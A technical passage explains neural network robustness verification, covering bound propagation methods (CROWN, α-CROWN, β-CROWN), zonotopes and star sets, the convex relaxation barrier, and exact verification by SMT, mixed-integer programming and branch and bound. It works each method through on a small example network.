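Most of the computation goes into finding l and u. In the small network they follow directly from the input box, but in a deeper one CROWN has to treat every hidden neuron as an output and substitute backwards from there. For m layers of n neurons each, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations, compared with mn² for IBP. Zhang and colleagues could still handle networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, which it bounds with tangent lines and lines between end points.

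CROWN sets the lower line's slope, α, to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the total area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is αl²/2 to the left of zero plus (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On large ReLU networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, CROWN certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did.

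### Tuning the lower slope

The line with the smallest area does not always give the best limit. For example, ReLU(z) − 0.5z equals 0.5|z|, so its minimum for z between −2 and 2 is 0. Replacing the ReLU with αz gives (α − 0.5)z, whose minimum over the interval is −2|α − 0.5|. This limit is −1 for both α = 0 and α = 1, the value CROWN's rule selects here, while α = 0.5 gives the true minimum of 0.

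CROWN's rule can even give a looser limit than IBP. Suppose a verifier needs a lower limit on B's score in the small network. The rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives B ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≥ −2, whereas IBP gives B ≥ 0. Setting both slopes to 0 also gives B ≥ 0.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treat the slopes as variables to optimise, in a method now known as α-CROWN. Write L(x, α) for the linear formula that backward substitution produces with slopes α. The method looks for

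the maximum over α of the minimum over x of L(x, α).

The inner minimum has the closed form given above, so ordinary machine-learning software can compute how the limit changes with each slope. α-CROWN repeatedly moves the slopes in the direction that raises the limit and clips them to the range from 0 to 1, much as PGD clips an input to the perturbation ball. In the example, starting from α = 0, each increase of 0.1 raises the limit by 0.2 until α reaches 0.5. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid limit, so stopping the search early can make the result looser but not unsound.

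Tuning leaves the limit on the small network's margin at −0.5. Both hidden outputs have negative weights, so the formula uses only their upper lines, whose slopes cannot be adjusted.

A more traditional way to get the best limit is linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints. Each unstable neuron has three constraints in the linear programme, h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Together they form a triangle in the plane of z and h, which is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU between l and u. If l and u are fixed, the best slopes in α-CROWN give the same limit as the linear programme. Xu and colleagues report that tuning the slopes can be ten to a hundred times as fast as solving the linear programme, because it runs on graphics processors.

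α-CROWN can also produce a tighter limit than such a linear programme. The limits l and u of a later neuron depend on the slopes of earlier ones, so α-CROWN can improve them along with the final answer. A linear programme has to treat them as constants, since making them variables would produce products of variables and the problem would no longer be linear. The comparison does depend on which constants the linear programme gets. When Xu and colleagues gave it the limits that α-CROWN had improved, it came out slightly ahead again. In the 2021 competition, the α,β-CROWN team decided not to use a linear programming solver to tighten its bounds, for the reason that α-CROWN can exceed one, as *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) records.

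These methods are now standard. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, combines them with branch and bound, and that Vibecheck tunes its slopes in a similar way. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, tries PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope also preserves the relations between neurons, but it carries its formulas forwards through the network. It describes every neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise symbols e1, e2 and so on, each ranging from −1 to 1. The ball for the small network is x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Weighted sums are exact, so z1 = e1 + e2, z2 = e1 − e2, and x − x comes out as zero. A neuron's limits are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the weights on its noise symbols.

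At an unstable ReLU, the verifier uses two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l) and adds a new noise symbol to cover the gap between them:

h = λz + δ + δ·e_new, where δ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and δ are 0.5, so

h1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3,

h2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4.

B's score is their sum, 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which lies between −1 and 3. The margin is therefore at least −0.5, the same bound that CROWN gives.

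The zonotope loses precision because the errors e3 and e4 vary freely, whereas in the real network the inputs determine how far each ReLU lies from its approximating line. The parallel lines also admit negative values of h, which a ReLU never returns, so the zonotope's lower limit for B is −1, below the 0 that IBP gives. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that neither shape contains the other. It also shows that λ can take any value from 0 to u/(u − l), and that λ = 0 turns the zonotope's output back into an interval.

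A zonotope method bounds every layer in one forward pass, so it needs no separate backward pass from each hidden neuron. It can use a lot of memory, however, because it stores one weight per neuron for each noise symbol. A ball around a CIFAR-10 image starts with 3,072 symbols, and each unstable neuron adds another.

CORA, which came sixth in 2026, uses zonotopes and processes many of them at once on a graphics processor. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses CORA on language models, describes CORA's general rule for an activation function, which is to approximate the function with a line and bound the error with an interval. PyRAT uses several kinds of zonotope, including some with extra inequality constraints. Its developers say the shared symbols let it handle the new VNN-LIB 2.0 properties that relate several inputs or networks, such as monotonicity.

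Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the noise symbols, so the set can be curved and non-convex. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) approximates an unstable ReLU with a quadratic curve and adds a bound on the error. The set's description grows with every layer, so the paper recommends simplifying it repeatedly for deep networks.

### Star sets

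A star set is like a zonotope, but its symbols must also satisfy a list of linear constraints. It stores a centre, the weights and the constraints. The constraints let it describe shapes that a zonotope can't, such as half of a box cut diagonally. Weighted sums are still exact, but finding a neuron's limits now requires solving a linear programme.

A star set can pass through an unstable ReLU in two ways. The approximate way adds a new symbol for h and the three triangle constraints, so h can no longer be negative. On the small network, this bounds B between 0 and 3, and the margin is again at least −0.5.

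The exact method splits the star in two. One part gets the constraint z ≥ 0 and keeps h = z, while the other gets z ≤ 0 and sets h to zero. This loses no precision. Two unstable neurons produce up to four stars, one for each case in the hand proof. The largest value of B across them is 2, which gives the true margin of 0.5. But each additional unstable neuron can double the number of stars.

NNV and nnenum both use star sets and try to delay the exact step as long as possible. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, NNV first searches randomly for counterexamples, then tries a relaxed star analysis, then a tighter one that uses zonotopes as a filter, and finally, where possible, an exact one. nnenum also works at several levels of abstraction, and its team has added preliminary support for bounding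 with single upper and lower lines, as CROWN does.

### The single-neuron barrier

Apart from IBP, all of these methods stop at −0.5 on the small network unless they split it into cases.

| Method | B is at least | B is at most | Margin is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 4 | −1.5 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| CROWN with its area rule | −2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| α-CROWN | 0 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Star set or linear programme with triangles | 0 | 3 | −0.5 |
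| True values | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identified the common cause, which is that each method replaces every ReLU separately with a convex region over the interval from l to u. The triangle is the smallest such region, so no method of this kind can give tighter bounds than a linear programme that uses the triangle for every neuron and computes every l and u as tightly as it can.

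At the point (1, 0), for example, z1 and z2 are both 1 and B scores 2. But each triangle allows its h to reach z/2 + 1 = 1.5 there, so the linear programme finds a score of 3. Tightening the limits on z1 and z2 can't lower this score, because −2 and 2 are already exact.

To find out how much this matters for trained networks, Salman and colleagues solved the full linear programme on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for two MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, at ε = 0.1. The fast method is backward substitution with fixed slopes, and the exact solver had a one-hour time limit.

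| How the network was trained | Certified, fast method | Certified, best linear programme | Certified, exact solver | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD examples | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| To be provable with the fast method | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that the best linear programme does not significantly narrow the gap. On the first network it gained almost ten percentage points over the fast method, but the exact solver gained another 27, which no relaxation of separate ReLUs could have reached. On the second network the whole gap is small because training had made the network suit the bounds. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier may therefore matter less for networks trained to be provably robust.

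They also compared radii on ten MNIST images. For networks without that kind of training, the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius the relaxations could certify.

They give three reasons why the bounds are loose. The relaxation treats each neuron separately over its own interval, ignoring how the inputs of neurons in the same layer depend on each other. Loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones. Each unstable neuron also adds some error of its own.

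### Looking at more than one ReLU at a time

A verifier can get past the barrier without considering neurons jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but includes the weighted sum that feeds it and the limits on each input to that sum. This is enough for the small network. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1,

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2.

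In the same way, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives B ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, and this bound is exact. The triangle for h1 could not express the first inequality because that inequality involves x2, not just the sum z1.

Other methods, such as kPoly and PRIMA, relax small groups of neurons together. In the small network, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at most 2, so h1 and h2 cannot both be large. Relaxing both units together under this constraint gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 ≤ 2, again the exact answer. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes kPoly and PRIMA as among the strongest incomplete verifiers of their time. α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes, which also add constraints across neurons.

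Baader and colleagues showed that a better-designed network can avoid the problem for many functions of one variable. Every piecewise linear function that never decreases has some ReLU network on which IBP is exact. CROWN's lines can also be exact on some network for any convex function. This includes |x|, for which no network makes IBP exact. Relaxing neurons jointly can be exact on some network for every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable.

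Baader and colleagues proved that even with two variables, no finite ReLU network can compute the maximum of x and y in a way that makes the triangle relaxation's bounds exact on every box.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a numerical example. The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the larger of its two inputs, so its output is at most 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, and adding the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 lowers the bound to 1. kPoly would not generate this constraint because it groups only unstable neurons, and this network has just one.

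Their main theorem, however, shows that even a relaxation that treats all neurons in a layer together, as tightly as any convex region allows, is inexact for some networks. In their example, the first layer's outputs (u1, u2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose true minimum over the reachable outputs is 1. A convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the function is 0. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0, and scaling up the final weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

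Considering several layers at once does not remove the problem. Mao and colleagues show that if each group of layers contains at most a fixed fraction of the network's layers, for any fraction below 100%, one can add layers that copy their inputs until no group spans both halves of the example. A relaxation of the entire network would be exact, but computing it is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

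According to the theorem, difficult networks exist for every such relaxation, but a particular trained network may not be one of them. A bound can also prove robustness without being exact.

Mao and colleagues also describe two ways to restore exactness. The first, which works for any network, is to rewrite it as an equivalent network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction uses the exact limits that the verifier is meant to compute, so it has no direct practical use. The second is to split the inputs into pieces and bound the outputs for each piece separately. In their worst-case comparison, joint relaxations never need more pieces than single-neuron ones, and in one example they need exponentially fewer.

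They conclude that convex relaxations can only be one component of a complete verifier, and suggest using joint relaxations to bound the subproblems in branch and bound. They write that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations for this, but Lemesle and colleagues list a tool, MN-BaB, that already uses joint relaxations with branch and bound.

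## Exact verification by solvers and branch and bound

A convex relaxation can fail to prove a true property, whereas the four-case table for the small network gave its exact margin. The network is linear within each case, so a linear programme can find the smallest margin there. The number of cases doubles with every unstable neuron, so a network with 300 unstable neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Every exact method is designed to avoid checking most of them individually.

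### Why the worst case is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Here the solution is a counterexample, which one can check by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, since a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

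The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each with three variables or negated variables. The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The translation works as follows:

1. Give the network one input x per variable, between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. A negated variable becomes 1 − x.
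2. For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3, compute y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3). This is 0 if all three entries are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The ReLU stops y from rising above 1 when several entries are true.
3. Add up the y values and require the total to equal n, the number of clauses.

Any input that meets this requirement satisfies the formula, provided that every x is exactly 0 or 1. But an input box also contains the values in between, and setting every x to 0.5 would satisfy any formula. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a tiny ε. As printed, this step fails because the expression equals 0 at x = 0.5, which is within the allowed range. A simple repair is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 instead. The left side equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so only 0 and 1 satisfy the equation.

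With this repair, the result also covers local robustness. Let class A always score n, and let class B score the sum of the y values minus the sum of the g values. Since each y is at most 1 and each g is at least 0, B scores at most n and can tie with A only at an input that satisfies the formula. The input box is the maximum-norm ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose coordinates are all 0.5. A complete verifier that counts ties as violations could therefore solve 3-SAT with a single robustness query.

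NP-completeness concerns the worst instances, and trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks built from logical formulas. Katz and colleagues expected their solver to perform poorly in the worst case but reasonably well in practice.

### Reluplex and lazy splitting

General-purpose SMT solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for a branch of mathematics such as linear arithmetic. One can encode each ReLU as an either-or choice, but the solvers then tend to enumerate the cases. Reluplex postpones these choices by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints.

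Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, z for its input and h for its output, and temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z). It keeps a current value for every variable. It first repairs any linear constraints that these values violate, then picks a ReLU whose h differs from ReLU(z) and corrects either z or h. This may violate a linear constraint again, so it repeats the process.

Take the small network with A at 1.5, and look for an input where B scores at least 1.5. All variables start at zero, which makes B's score too low. A run could go like this:

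1. Raise h1 to 1.5, so that B scores 1.5. Now h1 disagrees with z1, which is still 0.
2. Raise z1 to 1.5 by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. This makes z2 = 0.5, while h2 is still 0.
3. Raise h2 to 0.5. B now scores 2 and every constraint holds.

The solver found the counterexample (1, 0.5) without splitting the problem into cases. When A scores 2.5, no counterexample exists, and repairs alone might go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU, and at the fifth it splits the problem into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. A split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the ReLUs, the new bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

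Reluplex was tested on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the commercial optimisation solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Harder properties took much longer. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.

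Verification time also depends heavily on the size of the ball. Around one input, Reluplex proved robustness at a radius of 0.01 in 6 seconds, but needed 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1.

Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle calls, is the successor of Reluplex and also splits lazily.

### One ReLU as a mixed-integer constraint

A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. Mature solvers exist for such problems, and a ReLU fits the format. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode an unstable neuron h = ReLU(z), with limits l and u on z, by adding one variable a that must be 0 or 1:

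h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≤ u·a force h to be zero, so h ≥ z means z is not positive. If a = 1, the constraints h ≥ z and h ≤ z − l(1 − a) force h to equal z. Stable neurons need no such variable. The solver minimises the margin subject to these constraints, and a positive minimum proves the property.

Solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. In the small network, where l = −2 and u = 2, the two upper limits on h become 2a and z + 2(1 − a). The largest h they allow is z/2 + 1, reached when a = (z + 2)/4. This is the top edge of the triangle from the previous section, so the solver's first limit on the margin is again −0.5. The solver can improve on this only by fixing a to 0 or 1.

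The encoding works with any valid bounds l and u, but loose bounds slow down the solver. Tjeng and colleagues removed one optimisation at a time from their verifier and measured the average time per image on an MNIST network at ε = 0.1.

| Version | Time per image | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| All optimisations | 3.5 s | 0% |
| Linear programmes for all limits, without trying intervals first | 7.8 s | 0% |
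| Limits computed over all legal images, not just the ball | 58 s | 0.47% |
| The larger of −l and u used on both sides | 4,598 s | 3% |

The full version first computes each neuron's limits with interval arithmetic, which takes little compute. It then solves linear programmes only for neurons that still look unstable, because tighter limits on a stable neuron would not change the encoding.

The number of unstable neurons predicts running time much better than network size does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained to be provably robust had an average of 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the one trained on PGD examples had 546 and took 136 seconds. They also ran the solver on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, and it reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. That network had also been trained to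 be provably robust, and it misclassified 73% of the unperturbed test images.

Exact verification also shows how much an attack overestimates robustness. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.4, PGD left 60.8% of the test images correctly classified, but the true robust accuracy was 51.0%. For a network of the same design at ε = 0.1, the two figures differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Branch and bound

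Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, noticed that Reluplex and Planet, another SMT-based verifier, follow the same older scheme from optimisation, called branch and bound. It keeps a list of undecided problems, which at first contains only the whole perturbation ball, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a problem from the list.
2. Compute a lower limit on its margin. If the limit is positive, close the problem.
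3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the problem. If the margin is negative at any of them, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If neither step settles the problem, split it in two and put both parts on the list.

When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property. Here is the whole search for the small network with A at 2.5. It uses CROWN's lines to compute the limits and splits on the hidden units' inputs, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2.

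| Case | Lower limit on the margin | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.5 | splits on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | closes |
| z1 ≥ 0 | −0.5 | splits on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | closes |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | closes |

If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 is zero, and only h2 is still bounded by its upper line, z2/2 + 1. The margin is at least 1.5 − z2/2, which is never below 0.5, so this case needs no split on z2. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 equals z1, and the lower bound on the margin becomes 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. This is −0.5 at the corner (1, 1), where the upper line allows h2 to be 1 although its true value is 0. Splitting on z2 removes that error. The search closes three cases, one fewer than the table that lists every combination.

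Saving one case in four is not much, but the savings grow with the number of unstable neurons. If a verifier settles a case after 10 splits in a network with 50 unstable neurons, it doesn't have to check the 2⁴⁰ combinations of the other 40 neurons separately.

If A scores 1.5, the limit for the whole square is −0.5 − x1, which is lowest where x1 = 1. Running the network at one such point, (1, 0), gives a margin of −0.5, so the search finds a counterexample and ends before the first split.

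A branch-and-bound verifier has to choose which subproblem to take next, how to split it and how to bound it. The order matters mainly when the property is false, because a lucky choice can lead to a counterexample early. To prove a true property, the verifier has to close every subproblem, whatever the order. Bunel and colleagues always took the subproblem with the lowest bound. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to decide where to search.

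On 188 ACAS Xu properties, the best method that Bunel and colleagues derived from the scheme settled 98.4% within one hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours. The new method took 1.8 seconds on each case, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex and 1.5 milliseconds for Planet, but it needed far fewer cases because it recomputed the limits on every neuron after each split. The comparison slightly favours the new method because that method used Gurobi for its linear programmes, while Reluplex and Planet used a free and possibly slower solver.

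### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

That method did not split neurons at all. It cut the range of one input in half. On the small network, halving the range of x1 gives these limits:

- If x1 is between −1 and 0, the margin is at least 1.17, and the verifier closes the case.
- If x1 is between 0 and 1, the limit is −0.17, so the verifier halves the range again.
- If x1 is between 0 and 0.5, the margin is at least 0.7.
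- If x1 is between 0.5 and 1, the margin is at least 0.1.

This also requires closing three cases. Each half is a box, so every bounding method still applies, and no half can be empty, whereas a combination of neuron splits may describe no input. But halving an input's range leaves some neurons unstable, so the bounds approach the true minimum without necessarily reaching it. If A scored 2.01, making the true margin 0.01, the verifier would have to halve the range of x1 eight times and close nine cases, while splitting the two neurons would still require only three.

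The number of inputs matters even more. An ACAS Xu network has five, so halving their ranges soon makes the boxes small, whereas an MNIST image has 784. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, tested both kinds of splitting on convolutional MNIST networks. With 100 seconds for each of the easier properties, input splitting solved some but did much worse than BaBSR, a new neuron-splitting method, while Reluplex and Planet solved none.

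Current tools use both input splitting and neuron splitting. According to the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

### Choosing where to split

A poor choice produces two cases that are as hard as the original. For inputs, Bunel and colleagues compute a quick limit for both halves of every possible split, and pick the input whose worse half has the highest limit. On the ACAS Xu networks, this needed about a tenth as many cases as always halving the longest side. The small network shows a weakness in the rule. Splitting x1 gives limits of 1.17 and −0.17, and splitting x2 gives −0.17 twice, so the rule sees a tie, although only the split on x1 closes a case. (Bunel and colleagues mention comparing the better halves, or the products of the two limits, as alternatives.)

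A network may have thousands of unstable neurons, and bounding both sides of every split would take too long. BaBSR estimates the benefit instead. Leaving out a term for the neuron's bias, its score is

w · (−u·l)/(u − l),

where w is the weight with which the neuron's upper line enters the backward substitution. The fraction is the height of that line above the ReLU at z = 0. It is 1 for each neuron in the small network. For a neuron with limits −0.1 and 2 it is only 0.095, so a split would gain little. One backward pass through the network yields the scores of all neurons.

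BaBSR's score ignores how splitting one neuron affects others. Bunel and colleagues built small networks in which the neurons of a layer were highly correlated, so that fixing one nearly fixed others. BaBSR was among the worst methods on those networks, and a mixed-integer solver did best. The solver was also narrowly the best method on the hardest properties of a reduced MNIST network. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the estimates become misleading after many splits.

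Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) shortlists neurons by their BaBSR scores, then computes actual bounds for each and chooses the neuron with the best ones. In *Beta-CROWN*'s experiments on one CIFAR-10 network, FSB reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

### Multipliers for split constraints

When a verifier splits on z1 and takes the case z1 ≥ 0, CROWN can replace h1 with z1, but it then minimises over the whole box, including inputs where z1 is negative. This did no harm in the small network's search, but it generally loosens the bounds.

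The simplest example is to minimise x between −1 and 1, subject to x ≥ 0. The answer is 0, but a method that ignores the condition returns −1. β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of the condition and minimises

x − β·x, with β ≥ 0,

over the whole range. Wherever the condition holds, β·x is not negative, so the new expression is never larger than x, and its minimum is a valid lower limit for the original problem. That minimum is −|1 − β|, which is −1 for β = 0, −0.5 for β = 0.5, and 0 for β = 1. The right multiplier recovers the exact answer without a linear programming solver.

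In a network, every split neuron gets its own multiplier, and the extra terms join the backward substitution at that neuron's layer. For example, when both hidden units of the small network are active, B's score is 2·x1. Ignoring the conditions that z1 and z2 are nonnegative gives a lower limit of −2. Setting both multipliers to 1 subtracts z1 and z2 once each, which cancels all the terms and gives 0, the correct minimum.

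The verifier uses gradients to tune the multipliers together with the slopes α. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, so it can stop at any time. With the best values and fixed limits l and u, the bound equals that of the linear programme that includes the split conditions. Like α-CROWN, the method can improve on this bound by also tightening l and u.

The multipliers also detect empty cases. Suppose one split requires x ≥ 0 and another requires x + 0.5 ≤ 0, which no input satisfies. The expression to minimise is now

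x − β1·x + β2·(x + 0.5).

Setting β1 = 1 + β2 cancels the terms in x and leaves a lower bound of 0.5·β2. This bound grows without limit as β2 increases, so the verifier closes the case. Plain CROWN cannot recognise such cases, so Xu and colleagues' earlier verifier still needed a linear programming solver to be complete.

*Beta-CROWN* compares several verifiers on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit for each.

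| Bounding method | Choice of neuron | Average time | Average number of cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Xu and colleagues' verifier | its own | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same rule for choosing which neurons to split, the linear programme processed about one case every two seconds, while β-CROWN processed over 2,000 a second by bounding many at once on a graphics processor. The figures for the older methods come from their own publications, so differences in hardware account for some of the gap.

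A complete verifier stopped early is still sound, though incomplete, and stopping one early turned out to be an effective way past the single-neuron barrier. On one small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN proved 15.8% of the images robust. PRIMA, which relaxes groups of neurons together, proved 59.8% in an average of 42 seconds. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 72.7% in 7 seconds, close to the upper limit of 73.2% that PGD attacks set for any verifier. The gap was larger on a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, where β-CROWN proved 46.5% and the upper limit was 65.0%.

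### Cutting planes

A verifier can also strengthen the relaxation itself. A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that every real input satisfies but that some points of the relaxation break. For the small network, one such inequality is

h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1.

The inequality holds in all four cases. If both units are active, it becomes 2·x1 ≤ 1 + x1, which is true because x1 is at most 1. If only one is active, it reduces to x2 ≤ 1 or −x2 ≤ 1, depending on which one. If neither is active, it reduces to 0 ≤ 1 + x1. The relaxation's worst point, x = (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5, violates the inequality because 3 is more than 2.

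Like a split condition, a cut can enter bound propagation through a multiplier, here called γ. Minimise

2.5 − h1 − h2 + γ·(h1 + h2 − 1 − x1), with γ ≥ 0.

The bracket is never positive for a real input, so the result is a valid lower limit on the margin. For γ up to 1, substituting the upper lines for h1 and h2 turns the expression into 0.5 + γ − x1, which is at least γ − 0.5. Raising γ from 0 to 1 therefore raises the limit from the old −0.5 to 0.5, which is the exact margin, and the verifier proves the property without splitting.

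*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first bound propagation method that accepts arbitrary linear cuts. It takes the cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which generates them routinely, and uses them on far more cases than the solver could handle. The bounds are sound as long as every cut is valid, so the proof also relies on the solver's cuts.

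The α,β-CROWN team uses GCP-CROWN and still uses solvers. For smaller networks, its 2026 entry also solved the full mixed-integer encoding, with the bounds l and u from α-CROWN.

### Learning from closed cases

BICCOS, another component of α,β-CROWN, obtains cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has closed a case in which neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. In terms of the 0-or-1 variables of the mixed-integer encoding, that case has a1 = 1 and a2 = 0. The cut

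a1 − a2 ≤ 0

excludes this combination everywhere else in the search. Unlike the cut in the previous example, it removes real inputs, but only ones that the verifier has already proved safe. BICCOS also tries to drop splits that the proof did not need, since a shorter combination rules out more cases.

NeuralSAT expresses the same knowledge in logic. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as combining conflict-driven clause learning, the core technique of modern SAT solvers, with bounds on the network. Each unstable neuron becomes a true-or-false variable that records whether it is active. The search runs as follows:

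1. Decide the state of one neuron, and derive whatever follows from the clauses known so far.
2. Bound the network under these decisions. If a counterexample may still exist, decide another neuron.
3. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, find which decisions were responsible and record a clause that forbids them in combination.
4. Undo decisions back to the point where the new clause has a consequence, and continue.

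In the small network, the bounds rule out a counterexample whenever neuron 1 is inactive. The learned clause is "neuron 1 is active", and it holds for the rest of the search, whether neuron 2 is active or inactive.

Reluplex already did something similar. Katz and colleagues give the example of a contradiction that appears after eight nested splits but results from the fifth. The solver can then undo the eighth, seventh and sixth splits without exploring their other branches. This helps more when fewer decisions contribute to the contradiction. If every decision contributed, the clause excludes only that one case.

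NeuralSAT's developers also stress that it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. It came second in 2025 with the same settings throughout.

### Clipping away the part already proved

CROWN returns a linear lower bound on the margin. Branch and bound traditionally uses only the minimum of this bound, but the full formula also limits where a counterexample can lie. Over the small network's whole input square, the bound is 0.5 − x1, so every input with x1 below 0.5 has a positive margin, and any counterexample must have x1 between 0.5 and 1.

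A verifier can shrink the box to that strip and bound the network again. Both z1 and z2 now lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper line becomes 0.8·z + 0.4. The margin is then at least 1.7 − 1.6·x1, which is never below 0.1, so the property holds, again without any splitting.

Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, builds on this idea. It removes the parts of a case that the bounds have already proved and uses what is left to tighten the limits on hidden neurons. It works with both input and neuron splits. The team reported to the 2025 competition that it can reduce problem size and running time by over 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles into a stable state. Those problems have few inputs, so shrinking the input box helps directly, and the figure may not carry over to images. CORA's 2025 entry used a related procedure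 that repeatedly enclosed the set of inputs that could still be unsafe.

### Functions other than ReLU

Reluplex, Planet and the mixed-integer encoding all require piecewise-linear networks. Bunel and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that branch and bound can verify any network for which a suitable bounding method is available.

GenBaB is the part of α,β-CROWN that extends splitting to functions other than ReLU, such as sigmoids, sines and products of two neurons. It splits a neuron's range at some point and draws new bounding lines on each side. For z² between −1 and 1, the best upper line is the constant 1, which is too high by 1 at z = 0. After a split at zero, the upper lines are −z on the left and z on the right, and the largest error is 0.25. Each time the intervals are halved again, the largest error falls by a factor of four.

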